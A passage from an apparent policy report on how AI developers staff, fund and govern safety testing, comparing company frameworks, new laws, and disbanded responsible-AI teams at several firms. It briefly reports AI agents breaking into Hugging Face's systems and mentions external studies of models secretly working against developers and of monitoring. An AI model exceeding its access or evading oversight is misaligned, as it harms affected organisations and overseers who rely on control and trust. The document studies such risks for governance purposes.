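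Safety staff who are both independent and knowledgeable are expensive because the work takes many people. The Aerospace Corporation had about 2,200 technical staff, far more than the safety and responsible-AI teams in the earlier examples. A small team that attempts both for every product may do neither properly, and may have to focus on the few products where a mistake would do the most harm.

Diversity committees are a cheaper way to combine responsibility with local knowledge. Their members come from different departments, so they can take a decision back to the people who must carry it out. In *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, later research on more than 800 firms, Kalev and Dobbin again found that task forces worked well, while policies that existed only on paper often backfired. But a committee of product managers would have a conflict of interest when deciding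 whether to delay their own launches.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

The findings about responsibility and funding probably apply to AI firms, because they concern ordinary features of organisations, such as who pays whom and what staff have time to do. The findings about results are harder to apply, because AI firms often have neither a measure of harm comparable to a bank's count of bad loans nor an agreed standard comparable to NASA's written requirements for thousands of shuttle parts.

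An independent technical authority at NASA would have taken over an existing list of requirements and waivers, but one at an AI firm might first have to decide what a model must do to count as safe. Without such requirements, the authority couldn't easily tell an exception from a normal decision, and product managers could dispute each refusal as a matter of opinion.

Responsible-AI teams may find it easier than safety teams to learn from experience. A firm can test thousands of hiring decisions for bias and see whether a fix worked, but it can't wait for a series of catastrophes to judge its safety team. Banks' risk management faced a severe test only when the financial crisis came, and NASA treated foam strikes as a maintenance problem before the space shuttle Columbia's last flight. A long period without disaster is therefore weak evidence that safety staff are effective, or that a firm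 can do without them.

The job may also be harder at an AI firm than the bank results suggest. Bad loans hurt the bank that made them, so a good risk officer saves it money. An AI firm has less financial reason to appoint a strong safety officer when its users bear most of the harm, as in the earlier example of the six-week delay.

These studies also provide more evidence about having safety staff than about losing them. Kalev and colleagues found that workplaces rarely ended a diversity programme, so their estimates can't show whether gains disappear when a firm dismisses the people responsible. Some gains might last, for instance if those people had already changed how the firm hires. The relocation of the Crater analysis is closer to a reorganisation at an AI firm. The task and the software moved to Houston, but few of the engineers who understood the software's limits were willing to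 go with them.

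## Company frameworks and laws that need someone responsible

NASA kept the Crater analysis in its procedures after most of the people who understood it had left. Something similar could happen to an AI developer's safety framework, a published document that says which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A framework can require a test before every release without requiring the firm to keep staff who can run it. Laws in Europe and the United States now give these documents legal weight, so it matters whether a duty belongs to a team, an office or nobody.

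### From a test result to a decision at OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers three kinds of capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies to risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for a capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

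Before release, staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack exercise by human experts or a laboratory study.

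If the model has reached a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends releasing the model, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

The group has no authority to stop a release. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. The board of directors can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, but the framework gives neither the testers nor the advisory group a right to appeal to the board. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, or request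 a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, but neither step delays a release.

It matters who writes the Capabilities Report. In a hypothetical case, a model answers 58 of 100 questions about dangerous biology correctly, and the warning score is 60. An experienced tester notices that the model refused ten of the questions. It got 58 of the other 90 right, or 64%, so its real ability is probably above the warning score. Under the framework, testers should use a version of the model that rarely refuses and report observations like this one. A contractor who recorded only the score would tell the advisory group that the model was below the warning score, and the group would have no reason to ask for a deep dive.

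Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't identify the team that runs the tests, referring only to "our team" and the leader of the safety organisation. The first version, from December 2023, set up a dedicated Preparedness team, according to the summary in the AI policy database AGORA, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), but version 2 doesn't mention that job. OpenAI could therefore close the post or the team without changing the framework's text. Accounts differ on what happened to the Preparedness team in 2026, but version 2 had assigned it no duties.

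OpenAI has added more reviews since its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run (training that rewards good results) on an advanced model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a company post from November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. That is weaker than version 2 of the framework, under which the group reviews every release the framework covers, but a blog post is not a rule and the wording may be loose. The new reviews will require more evidence earlier in development, and people who can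 judge it.

### Anthropic's officer and Google DeepMind's councils

At Anthropic, one senior employee has formal responsibility for the safety framework. Version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The company's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.

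The officer also approves relevant development and deployment decisions, interprets the policy, receives complaints about breaches and monitors whether the work has enough resources. These powers come closer to stop authority than any the Safety Advisory Group has. But the procedure for Risk Reports has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and the policy gives the officer no fixed term or protection from dismissal.

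Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But they must approve it if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk competitors already create. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy.

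| Task | Who holds it at OpenAI | Who holds it at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |
| Writing the assessment | Nobody in particular | "Subject matter experts", with no named team |
| Advising | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues, and usually outside experts |
| Deciding | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
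| Securing staff and money | Chief executive or a designee | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Reviewing the decision | Board, which can reverse it | Board and trust, which must approve some decisions |

Neither company's framework gives a duty to a named team. Each is precise about who decides and vague about who does the technical work.

That vagueness has mattered more at Anthropic since version 3.0 of the policy (February 2026). Under earlier versions, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay if it has a significant lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that it has contained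 catastrophic risk. In most other cases, a worrying test result leads to a written argument about risks and benefits instead of a fixed response. A written argument depends more on who writes it than a fixed rule does, so losing the experts who draft and criticise its Risk Reports would now hurt Anthropic more.

Anthropic's policy has some safeguards against a weak report. At least 200 employees must see the unredacted version, and staff can complain anonymously to more than one person. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the recipients must be a board member. Roughly once a year, an outside firm also checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were sound.

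Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives approval decisions to committees. It sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. The February 2025 version listed several bodies that might approve the company's response when a model neared one of these levels, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. The September 2025 version requires the appropriate governance body to accept a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the company releases such a model. Outsiders can't tell from the wording which committee will decide or who will prepare the case.

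### What the laws require inside a firm

GovAI notes that company frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The laws and the code below differ in how far they regulate a developer's internal organisation.

| Rule | Date of effect | What it requires inside the firm | Who holds the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | The AI Act's duties began on 2 August 2025, and enforcement on 2 August 2026 | Clear responsibilities, adequate resources and qualified evaluators | Directors, executives and operational teams |
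| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A published framework, internal governance practices and a reporting channel for staff | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A published framework and reports of safety incidents | The company |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Independent audits | The company, with an outside auditor |

The EU code goes furthest. It is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show compliance with the AI Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models. A signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. Under the code, a firm can, for example, give the support and monitoring role to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development. This resembles the Columbia investigators'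 recommendation to separate safety decisions from cost and schedule.

The code also requires enough staff, money, information and computing power for the work. The people who test models must have relevant expertise, which they can show through a doctorate, recognised publications or several years of experience. Of all these rules, this requirement comes closest to protecting research capacity, because a firm that replaced its testers with unqualified staff would break its commitments. But the firm could meet it with new employees or contractors who had never worked with its models.

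California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger firms must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the firm's internal governance practices for carrying out its safety processes, but the firm chooses those practices, so it could create a powerful safety office or give the work to a product manager.

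The law bars retaliation against staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous reporting channel, update them monthly on any investigation and share the reports with directors and officers quarterly. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a breach. Neither law stops a firm from eliminating someone's job for an unrelated business reason.

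Because a firm must follow the framework it publishes, small differences in wording can have legal consequences. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, and its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before such models are used on a large scale inside the company. But the description of the risk beside that requirement refers to models that can also carry out long tasks without human direction. OpenAI said its tests showed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so the safeguards weren't necessary. It told Fortune it was confident that it had complied, and it also called the wording ambiguous, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *OpenAI May Have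 Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026).

The text can be read either way, and the allegation alone doesn't establish a violation. But the dispute shows how much can depend on the staff who measure a model's abilities and interpret the rules. At Anthropic, interpreting the rules is part of the Responsible Scaling Officer's job. OpenAI's framework lets the Safety Advisory Group decide whether the framework covers a given model, but gives no one the general task of interpreting the rest.

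In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets SB 53 and the EU code. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also uses separate documents to address legal requirements that exceed or differ from its policy. Separating the documents may make the legal duties clearer, but it also lets a firm keep ambitious promises out of the document that regulators are most likely to enforce.

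The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the act much closer to California's SB 53, which has no such requirement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. A firm can hardly meet a 72-hour deadline unless someone there already knows how to recognise an incident, so the deadline may do more to preserve a competent team than a general promise of good governance would.

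Illinois's audits could matter for a similar reason. An auditor who asks to see last year's test results and speak to the people who produced them may discover that those people have left, which an auditor who only compares documents may miss.

### If a firm dissolves its testing team

Suppose a large developer operates in California and the EU and has a team of 12 that runs the tests in its safety framework. These include 30 automated tests on each new model, and the team designs a more in-depth test whenever the results look odd. The firm then dissolves the team. Eight people leave, four join product groups, and a contractor takes over the automated tests.

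If a firm loses its safety team, what it must disclose in California depends mainly on how it wrote its framework. If the framework says a dedicated safety team will run the tests, the firm would probably have to change the text. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification. If the framework says only that "we" test every model, the firm could leave the text unchanged. It must still publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and it can't make a materially misleading statement about them. But it doesn't have to announce the loss or say how many people now do the work.

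European regulators would probably learn more. Under the EU code, a firm's framework describes how it assigns responsibility for serious risks, so the firm would have to update the framework if it gave the old team a role. The firm must send the revised framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it, but much of it can stay confidential. If the firm had also adopted a policy like Anthropic's, it would have to discuss noteworthy changes to its safeguards in its next Risk Report, perhaps six months later. Whether losing the testing team counts as such a change would be a matter of judgement.

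After a staff member leaves, the firm must still have someone run the promised tests, write the assessments, report incidents and send California regular summaries of risks from the firm's internal use of its models. In the EU, it must also make someone responsible for each part of the process and use suitably qualified testers. If the person who left held a required office, such as Responsible Scaling Officer under Anthropic's policy, the firm would have to appoint a successor.

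None of these rules requires the firm to keep the team together, retain its members or consult the board before dissolving it. The rules also don't require the four people in product groups to keep reading outside safety research. Deep dives are especially easy to lose. Under OpenAI's framework, the automated tests are compulsory, but a deep dive happens only when the Safety Advisory Group thinks it needs more evidence. A firm with similar rules could run all 30 automated tests, order no deep dives for a year and still comply. Its records would not show whether this was because its models gave no cause for concern or because nobody knew what to look for.

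Dissolving the team could also make it less clear which employees have SB 53's special protection. The original 12 were clearly responsible for assessing severe risks. An engineer in a product group who reviews the contractor's results on Friday afternoons may not know whether the law covers her, and she may be the only employee who notices a problem.

Outside assessors could fill part of the gap. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements for four organisations to examine its models and safeguards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.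 The four organisations will get unusually deep access, including to source code and training data.

The agreements also show why outsiders are an imperfect substitute for internal staff. The assessors will rely on talking to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, and Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers. If a firm had dismissed those people, its assessors would have fewer people to question and fewer who could use their findings. The reported terms cover access and publication but include no power to delay a release.

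A firm may also face legal action over poor testing even if it broke no rule about its framework. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests. The claims include public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. If such suits succeed, firms will have a financial reason to keep good testers. But this one came four months after the attack, and the court will judge OpenAI's conduct rather than whether it employed enough safety researchers.

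### Legal protection or more paperwork

The argument that legal duties protect safety staff rests mainly on the bargaining power those duties give them inside the firm. Legal risk was already the strongest argument available to the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed. A safety manager who faces a budget cut can now say that the firm has publicly promised to run certain tests, that California can fine it up to $1 million for a violation, and that nobody else knows how to run the tests. Before these laws, she could appeal only to ethics or the firm's reputation.

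This argument is a stronger case for keeping the tests than for keeping the team that runs them. The finance director could reply that a contractor will run the same tests for half the price. To defend the team, the manager would have to show that the contractor's work would fall short of the law. That is easier under the EU code, which requires qualified staff and adequate resources, than under SB 53.

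However, legal duties could turn researchers into compliance staff, as busy with administration as the industrial safety professionals whom Provan, Rae and Dekker observed. If eight researchers each spent five weeks on every risk report, each would spend ten weeks a year on reports if they were due every six months, and twenty if they were due every three.

Some of the time spent on compliance would still go to research. A researcher who has to explain why a model is safe may discover that a test is unreliable, and a deadline gives her a reason to investigate it now. Laws that require evidence and judgement are therefore less likely to crowd out research than laws a firm can satisfy by updating the numbers in last year's report.

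SB 53 also gives firms a reason to promise less in their published frameworks, because the state can enforce what they commit to. A company that writes "we will conduct appropriate evaluations" keeps more freedom to reorganise than one that names its testing team and states the team's size and budget. This incentive could affect the next version of OpenAI's framework and those of other developers, but it can't explain why OpenAI left the Preparedness team out of version 2, which it published five months before SB 53 became law.

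A legislature could reduce the incentive for firms to keep their frameworks vague by requiring every large developer to report the same facts, such as how many people test its models, who can overrule them and how many left during the year. The reported staff could still spend all their time filling in forms, so an auditor would also need to ask what they had discovered and whether the firm had changed a release because of it.

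## Cuts to responsible-AI teams at Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta each shrank, split or closed a responsible-AI team between 2020 and 2024, before any of the laws on safety frameworks took effect. The companies disclosed little about how many people these teams employed or who took over their work. Most of what outsiders know comes from company statements, former staff and reporters' unnamed sources.

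### Google's Ethical AI team, 2020–2021

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Ethical AI, a small team in Google's research division that studied bias and other social harms of AI. In 2020, Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the kind of language model that now runs chatbots. It argued that ever larger models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from unchecked web text, and produce fluent writing that readers mistake for a sign of understanding.

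That November, a Google manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google wouldn't tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. On 2 December, Google told her it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff that Gebru had sent the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline. He said the reviewers found that it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of her team replied that Google's researchers often gave reviewers a day's notice or less. The paper came out at a conference in March 2021, after Gebru had left, so the dispute was about whether Google would let its employees publish it. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid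 off one of its responsible AI teams* calls her departure a firing and wrongly says it came after she published the paper.

Many outside researchers supported Gebru. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (2021) opens with a chapter that places her treatment in a long history of abuse of Black women.

Mitchell criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. Google locked Mitchell out of her work account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules, including by copying confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had lost her job for raising concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

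Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, reported that Google was centralising its responsible-AI teams. Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering, took charge of a new centre of expertise. *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* describes the reorganisation as a response to both dismissals, but Google announced it the day before Mitchell's.

The rest of the team moved under Croak, but Platformer reported that several more of the department's leaders left after the public argument. Gebru founded a research institute, and Mitchell joined Hugging Face. In May 2021, Croak said that Google planned to double its AI ethics research staff to 200, according to the Wall Street Journal.

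Google therefore planned to add far more researchers than it had lost, but it may have damaged its research in ways that headcount doesn't measure. A researcher who watched two managers leave after a dispute over a paper might choose a safer subject next time. Ahmed and colleagues' publication counts can't show this effect either, because they pool the years from 2010 to 2022.

### Google's Responsible Innovation team, 2024 and after

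Google's Responsible Innovation team, known as RESIN, had roughly 30 members and was based in the global affairs division. It reviewed new products against the company's AI principles. According to Best of AI's summary of a Wired report, the team did more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the chatbot Bard. That is about ten a week, or 17 per member over the year. The total doesn't show how many reviews changed a product.

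In January 2024, RESIN's founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left the team and Google split it up. Wired's report, *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, relied on four unnamed people familiar with the changes. About 90% of the staff, or 27 people, moved to the trust and safety team, while the other three or so stayed where they were. No one appeared to have lost their job. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but wouldn't give details.

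Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* adds that trust and safety was also part of global affairs. Most of the reviewers therefore stayed in the same division, with a new manager and without the person who had built the team. The effect on governance capacity depends largely on whether product teams still had to pass a review against the AI principles before launch, and on who could refuse approval. If the same people kept that authority, the split may have changed little.

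That April, Google announced that it was moving staff to trust and safety. RESIN's reviewers were probably among them, though Google didn't name the team in its statement. Google said it was investing more in testing and evaluating AI there, but that doesn't show who had the authority to reject a product.

In 2026, Google also decided to move roughly 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs. DIGITIMES reported that the transfer was part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September, and that some employees feared it would reduce the team's independence and its ability to spot cybersecurity threats in new models. RESIN had carried out its 500 reviews from global affairs, so a team can evidently review products from there. But RESIN's reviewers could work largely from what product teams told them, whereas people who test a model for dangerous abilities need early access to the model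 itself.

The 2026 move also went in the opposite direction from the one in 2024, when Google transferred responsible-AI researchers into DeepMind. It is unclear how many of those researchers were among the 90.

### Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, 2021–2022

Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability, led by Rumman Chowdhury, studied the harm that the company's algorithms might do. Its best-known work was on the software that cropped photographs for previews in users' feeds. The software estimated which part of a picture people would look at first and kept that part. In 2020, users posted examples in which it had kept a white face and cut out a Black one.

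Three Twitter researchers, Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra, tested whether the company's image-cropping software treated groups equally for *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They joined pairs of photographs of people from different groups and recorded which person the software kept. Under equal treatment, it would have kept each group equally often. Twitter reported an 8% difference from equal treatment in favour of women over men and a 4% difference in favour of white people over Black people. Between white and Black women, the difference was 7%.

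The researchers concluded that a better fairness score wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the software also took away people's choice about how to present themselves. They recommended letting users decide. Twitter stopped cropping ordinary photographs in its phone apps in May 2021, the same month it published the results. The study wasn't the only reason for the change, because the company had already promised to rely less on automatic cropping after public complaints. Still, few responsible-AI teams have published both a measurement of a flaw in their employer's product and a recommendation that matched what the company then did.

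That summer, the team released the cropping code and offered prizes to outsiders who could find other harms in it. Security researchers had long received such "bounties" for finding software flaws, but a bounty for bias was new. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces and found that the software tended to favor them when they looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, the contest let Twitter acquire outside knowledge cheaply, but the company still needed its own specialists to write the rules, judge the entries and decide what the results meant for the product.

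Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022. On 4 November, the company laid off about half its workforce, including Chowdhury and, according to press reports, all but one member of her team. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* lists Twitter among the companies that cut staff responsible for ethical AI.

Unlike the staff of RESIN, these people left the company altogether. The published study and the code survived, so another engineer could repeat the cropping test. Users also kept the uncropped pictures, which didn't require anyone to maintain a fairness test. But the people most likely to think of running a similar test on a new algorithm had gone. A team's fixes can therefore outlast it even when the firm loses the ability to find new problems.

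### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, 2020–2023

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to particular products. It peaked in 2020 at about 30 employees, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Platformer's account of its closure draws on unnamed current and former employees, a memo written by the team, and a recording of an internal meeting. One former employee said that colleagues would read the principles from the Office of Responsible AI and not know how they applied. The team showed them how and wrote rules where none existed.

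The team designed a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which product designers imagined the harms a system might cause and discussed them while they could still change the design. The team later examined the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products.

In 2022, the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written descriptions. The team's researchers had found that a prompt naming only an artist and a medium, such as painting or sculpture, could produce images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. They warned that this could hurt both the artists and Microsoft's reputation. They also questioned OpenAI's terms of service, which gave users full ownership of their images, because a user might then own a near-copy of someone else's work.

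The memo suggested remedies such as blocking prompts that named living artists, or creating a marketplace that offered an artist's real work to anyone who searched for that artist's name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither idea before it launched the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible-AI team.

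Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft may have made other changes. Settling the matter would require knowing what the company changed and whether the launched version could still imitate artists as easily. Even so, the memo is unusually good evidence of what the team contributed. Team members found a specific problem by testing an unreleased product, explained how it could affect the company's brand, and proposed fixes, but they had no power to insist on them.

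Microsoft reorganised the team in October 2022 and left it with about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, told staff that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wanted OpenAI's latest models in customers' hands very quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm the company's products could do to society. He declined, but said of the team, "It's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving," and explained that more of the work was moving into product groups. This part of the account comes from the recording, so it is more reliable than the employees' recollections.

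Most members of the team took other jobs inside Microsoft. Platformer reports that the team had 30 members in 2020 and seven after the reorganisation, but doesn't give its size just before the reorganisation, so the fall may not have happened all at once. The remaining members said they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, during company-wide layoffs of 10,000 employees, Montgomery told them on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

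Although both could be called disbanding, the October transfers and the March layoffs probably had different effects. The people who were transferred could still use what they knew if their new managers gave them time. The layoffs removed people who were studying the risks of OpenAI's technology just as Microsoft was adding it to more products.

Microsoft reports that Scott is one of the two leaders of its Responsible AI Council, which gives responsible-AI staff access to someone who can overrule almost any product manager. But by Montgomery's account, Scott was also one of the people pressing for speed, a conflict that the Columbia investigators would have recognised.

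### Microsoft's staffing figures

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, and Platformer counted three groups at the company that still worked on AI risks after the closure. Microsoft told Platformer that it had increased the number of people accountable for its AI principles over the previous six years. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) later stated that the company's "responsible AI community" grew by 16.6% in the second half of 2023, from 350 members to more than 400, which implies about 408.

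A team of seven would have made up 2% of that community of 350, and even at its peak of 30, the Ethics and Society team would have made up less than 9%. Judging Microsoft's total effort by this team's closure would therefore overlook most of the people doing the work.

However, the figures don't show that Microsoft replaced the team it closed. They start in mid-2023, after the layoffs, so they don't cover the period when the team existed. They also count people with very different jobs. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that more than half of the 400 worked on responsible AI full-time, and that the additions included existing employees as well as new hires. The count may therefore rise when an existing employee takes on some responsible-AI work, even if Microsoft hires nobody.

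The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, tried to allow for this in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024). It counted the 400 people as about 300 full-time jobs, compared that with an outside estimate that Microsoft had 7,133 AI employees in March 2023, and concluded that at most 4% of the company's AI workforce worked on responsibility. The calculation gives a sense of scale, but 300 is a guess. If 200 people worked on responsibility full-time and the other 200 spent one day a week on it, the total would be 240 jobs, or 3.4%. If the other 200 spent four days a week on it, the total would be 360, or 5%.

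Members of the responsible-AI community don't necessarily check other people's products. Some build custom AI systems for Microsoft's customers, and in the year to June 2026 they submitted about 30% of the cases in the company's Sensitive Uses review, asking for advice or approval. These members may be very useful because they know both the rules and the product, but they can't independently review their own projects.

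Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists researchers, engineers, the red team and the network of "champions", which the company began in 2020, as part of the community. The latest edition, the *2026 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, came out on 1 September 2026. Neither edition gives a staff total in its description of the community, so the 2024 report's figure can't show how many people do the work now.

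The 2026 edition shows that the work has continued. Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 Sensitive Uses submissions since 2019, almost a quarter of which arrived in the twelve months to June 2026. But more cases could mean wider coverage, less time for each case, or both, depending on how many reviewers the company has.

Microsoft also says that its policy, engineering and research staff now maintain guidance that turns the company's rules into instructions engineers can follow. This is similar to the work the former Ethics and Society employee described, which suggests that Microsoft continued or rebuilt at least part of the team's function. But a description from 2026 can't show who helped product teams in spring 2023, when Microsoft was adding OpenAI's models to its products fastest.

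### Meta's Responsible AI team, 2023

According to ITPro, Meta's Responsible AI team worked to improve how the company trained its AI systems. The team's products included Fairness Flow, a set of tools that Meta described publicly in 2021. Engineers could use it to compare how well a model worked for different groups of people. For example, a team whose model flagged harmful posts could check whether it made more mistakes with one group's posts than another's.

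ITPro's article relays reports from several other outlets. Business Insider had reported that a restructuring earlier in 2023 left Meta's responsible-AI group "a shell of a team", and that the team had little autonomy and had to work through a lot of bureaucracy. In November, The Information reported that Meta was breaking up what remained. Most public details about the team's condition come from such reports, but Meta confirmed to Reuters that it was moving the staff, which it said would bring them closer to the development of its core products.

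Some members of Meta's former responsible-AI team moved to the generative-AI product group, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Those in the product group could still influence how Meta's models behaved, but those in infrastructure may have had less opportunity, since their work could range from testing tools to managing computing power. Jon Carvill, a communications director at Meta, said the company would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and the former team members would continue to support that work across the company, but he didn't say how much of their time it would take.

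ITPro called the team "completely gutted", which may describe the team accurately but gives little information about the work its members did afterwards. Meta's assurances are just as hard to check. A specialist who went from spending five days a week on fairness to half a day would still be supporting responsible AI, but with 90% less time.

The earlier restructuring also makes the effect of the November change difficult to judge. If the team had already lost most of its capacity by October 2023, a researcher who compared Meta's responsible-AI work that month with its work in January 2024 would find little difference and might conclude that the closure had done no harm. A fair comparison would have to start before the first restructuring and separate the effects of these changes from those of later ones, such as the plan to automate most product risk reviews, which NPR reported in 2025.

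### The cases side by side

| Date | Team | Size | Fate | What is not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to February 2021 | Google, Ethical AI | No firm figure | Both leaders left in disputed circumstances; the team moved under a new executive | Whether the remaining researchers avoided contentious subjects |
| January 2024 | Google, Responsible Innovation | About 30 | Leader left; about 90% of staff moved to trust and safety | Who could refuse a product after the split |
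| Planned for September 2026 | Google DeepMind, responsibility team | About 90 | Transfer to global affairs | Whether the team keeps early access to models |
| November 2022 | Twitter, machine-learning ethics | No firm figure | Layoffs of nearly the whole team | Whether anyone still tests the platform's algorithms for bias |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | About 30 in 2020; about seven at closure | Most staff moved to other groups; Microsoft laid off the rest | What the company changed after the image memo, and who helped product teams in the following months |
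| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | No firm figure | Dispersal to generative-AI and infrastructure groups | How much time former members still spend on responsible AI |

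## Safety teams dissolved or reorganised at OpenAI and xAI

Between May 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that worked on the safety of advanced AI. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had closed a fourth, which the company denied. The teams that Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta cut had mostly studied products that were in use or close to launch. Much of the OpenAI teams' work concerned systems that did not yet exist, so the company's products offer even less evidence of what those teams achieved.

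| Team | Task | Size | Lifespan | Fate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI far more capable than people | About 25 at closure | July 2023 to May 2024 | Both leaders left; OpenAI reassigned the rest | Public resignations; about six unnamed sources |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on preparing for highly capable AI | Not published | Closed in October 2024 | Leader left; members moved to other teams | The leader's farewell statements |
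| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's stated mission | Seven at closure | September 2024 to early 2026 | All seven moved to other teams | One news report |
| Preparedness | Measuring and limiting catastrophic risks | Not published | Began in late 2023 | Disputed | Conflicting accounts from the Financial Times and OpenAI |

### Superalignment and the promised computing power

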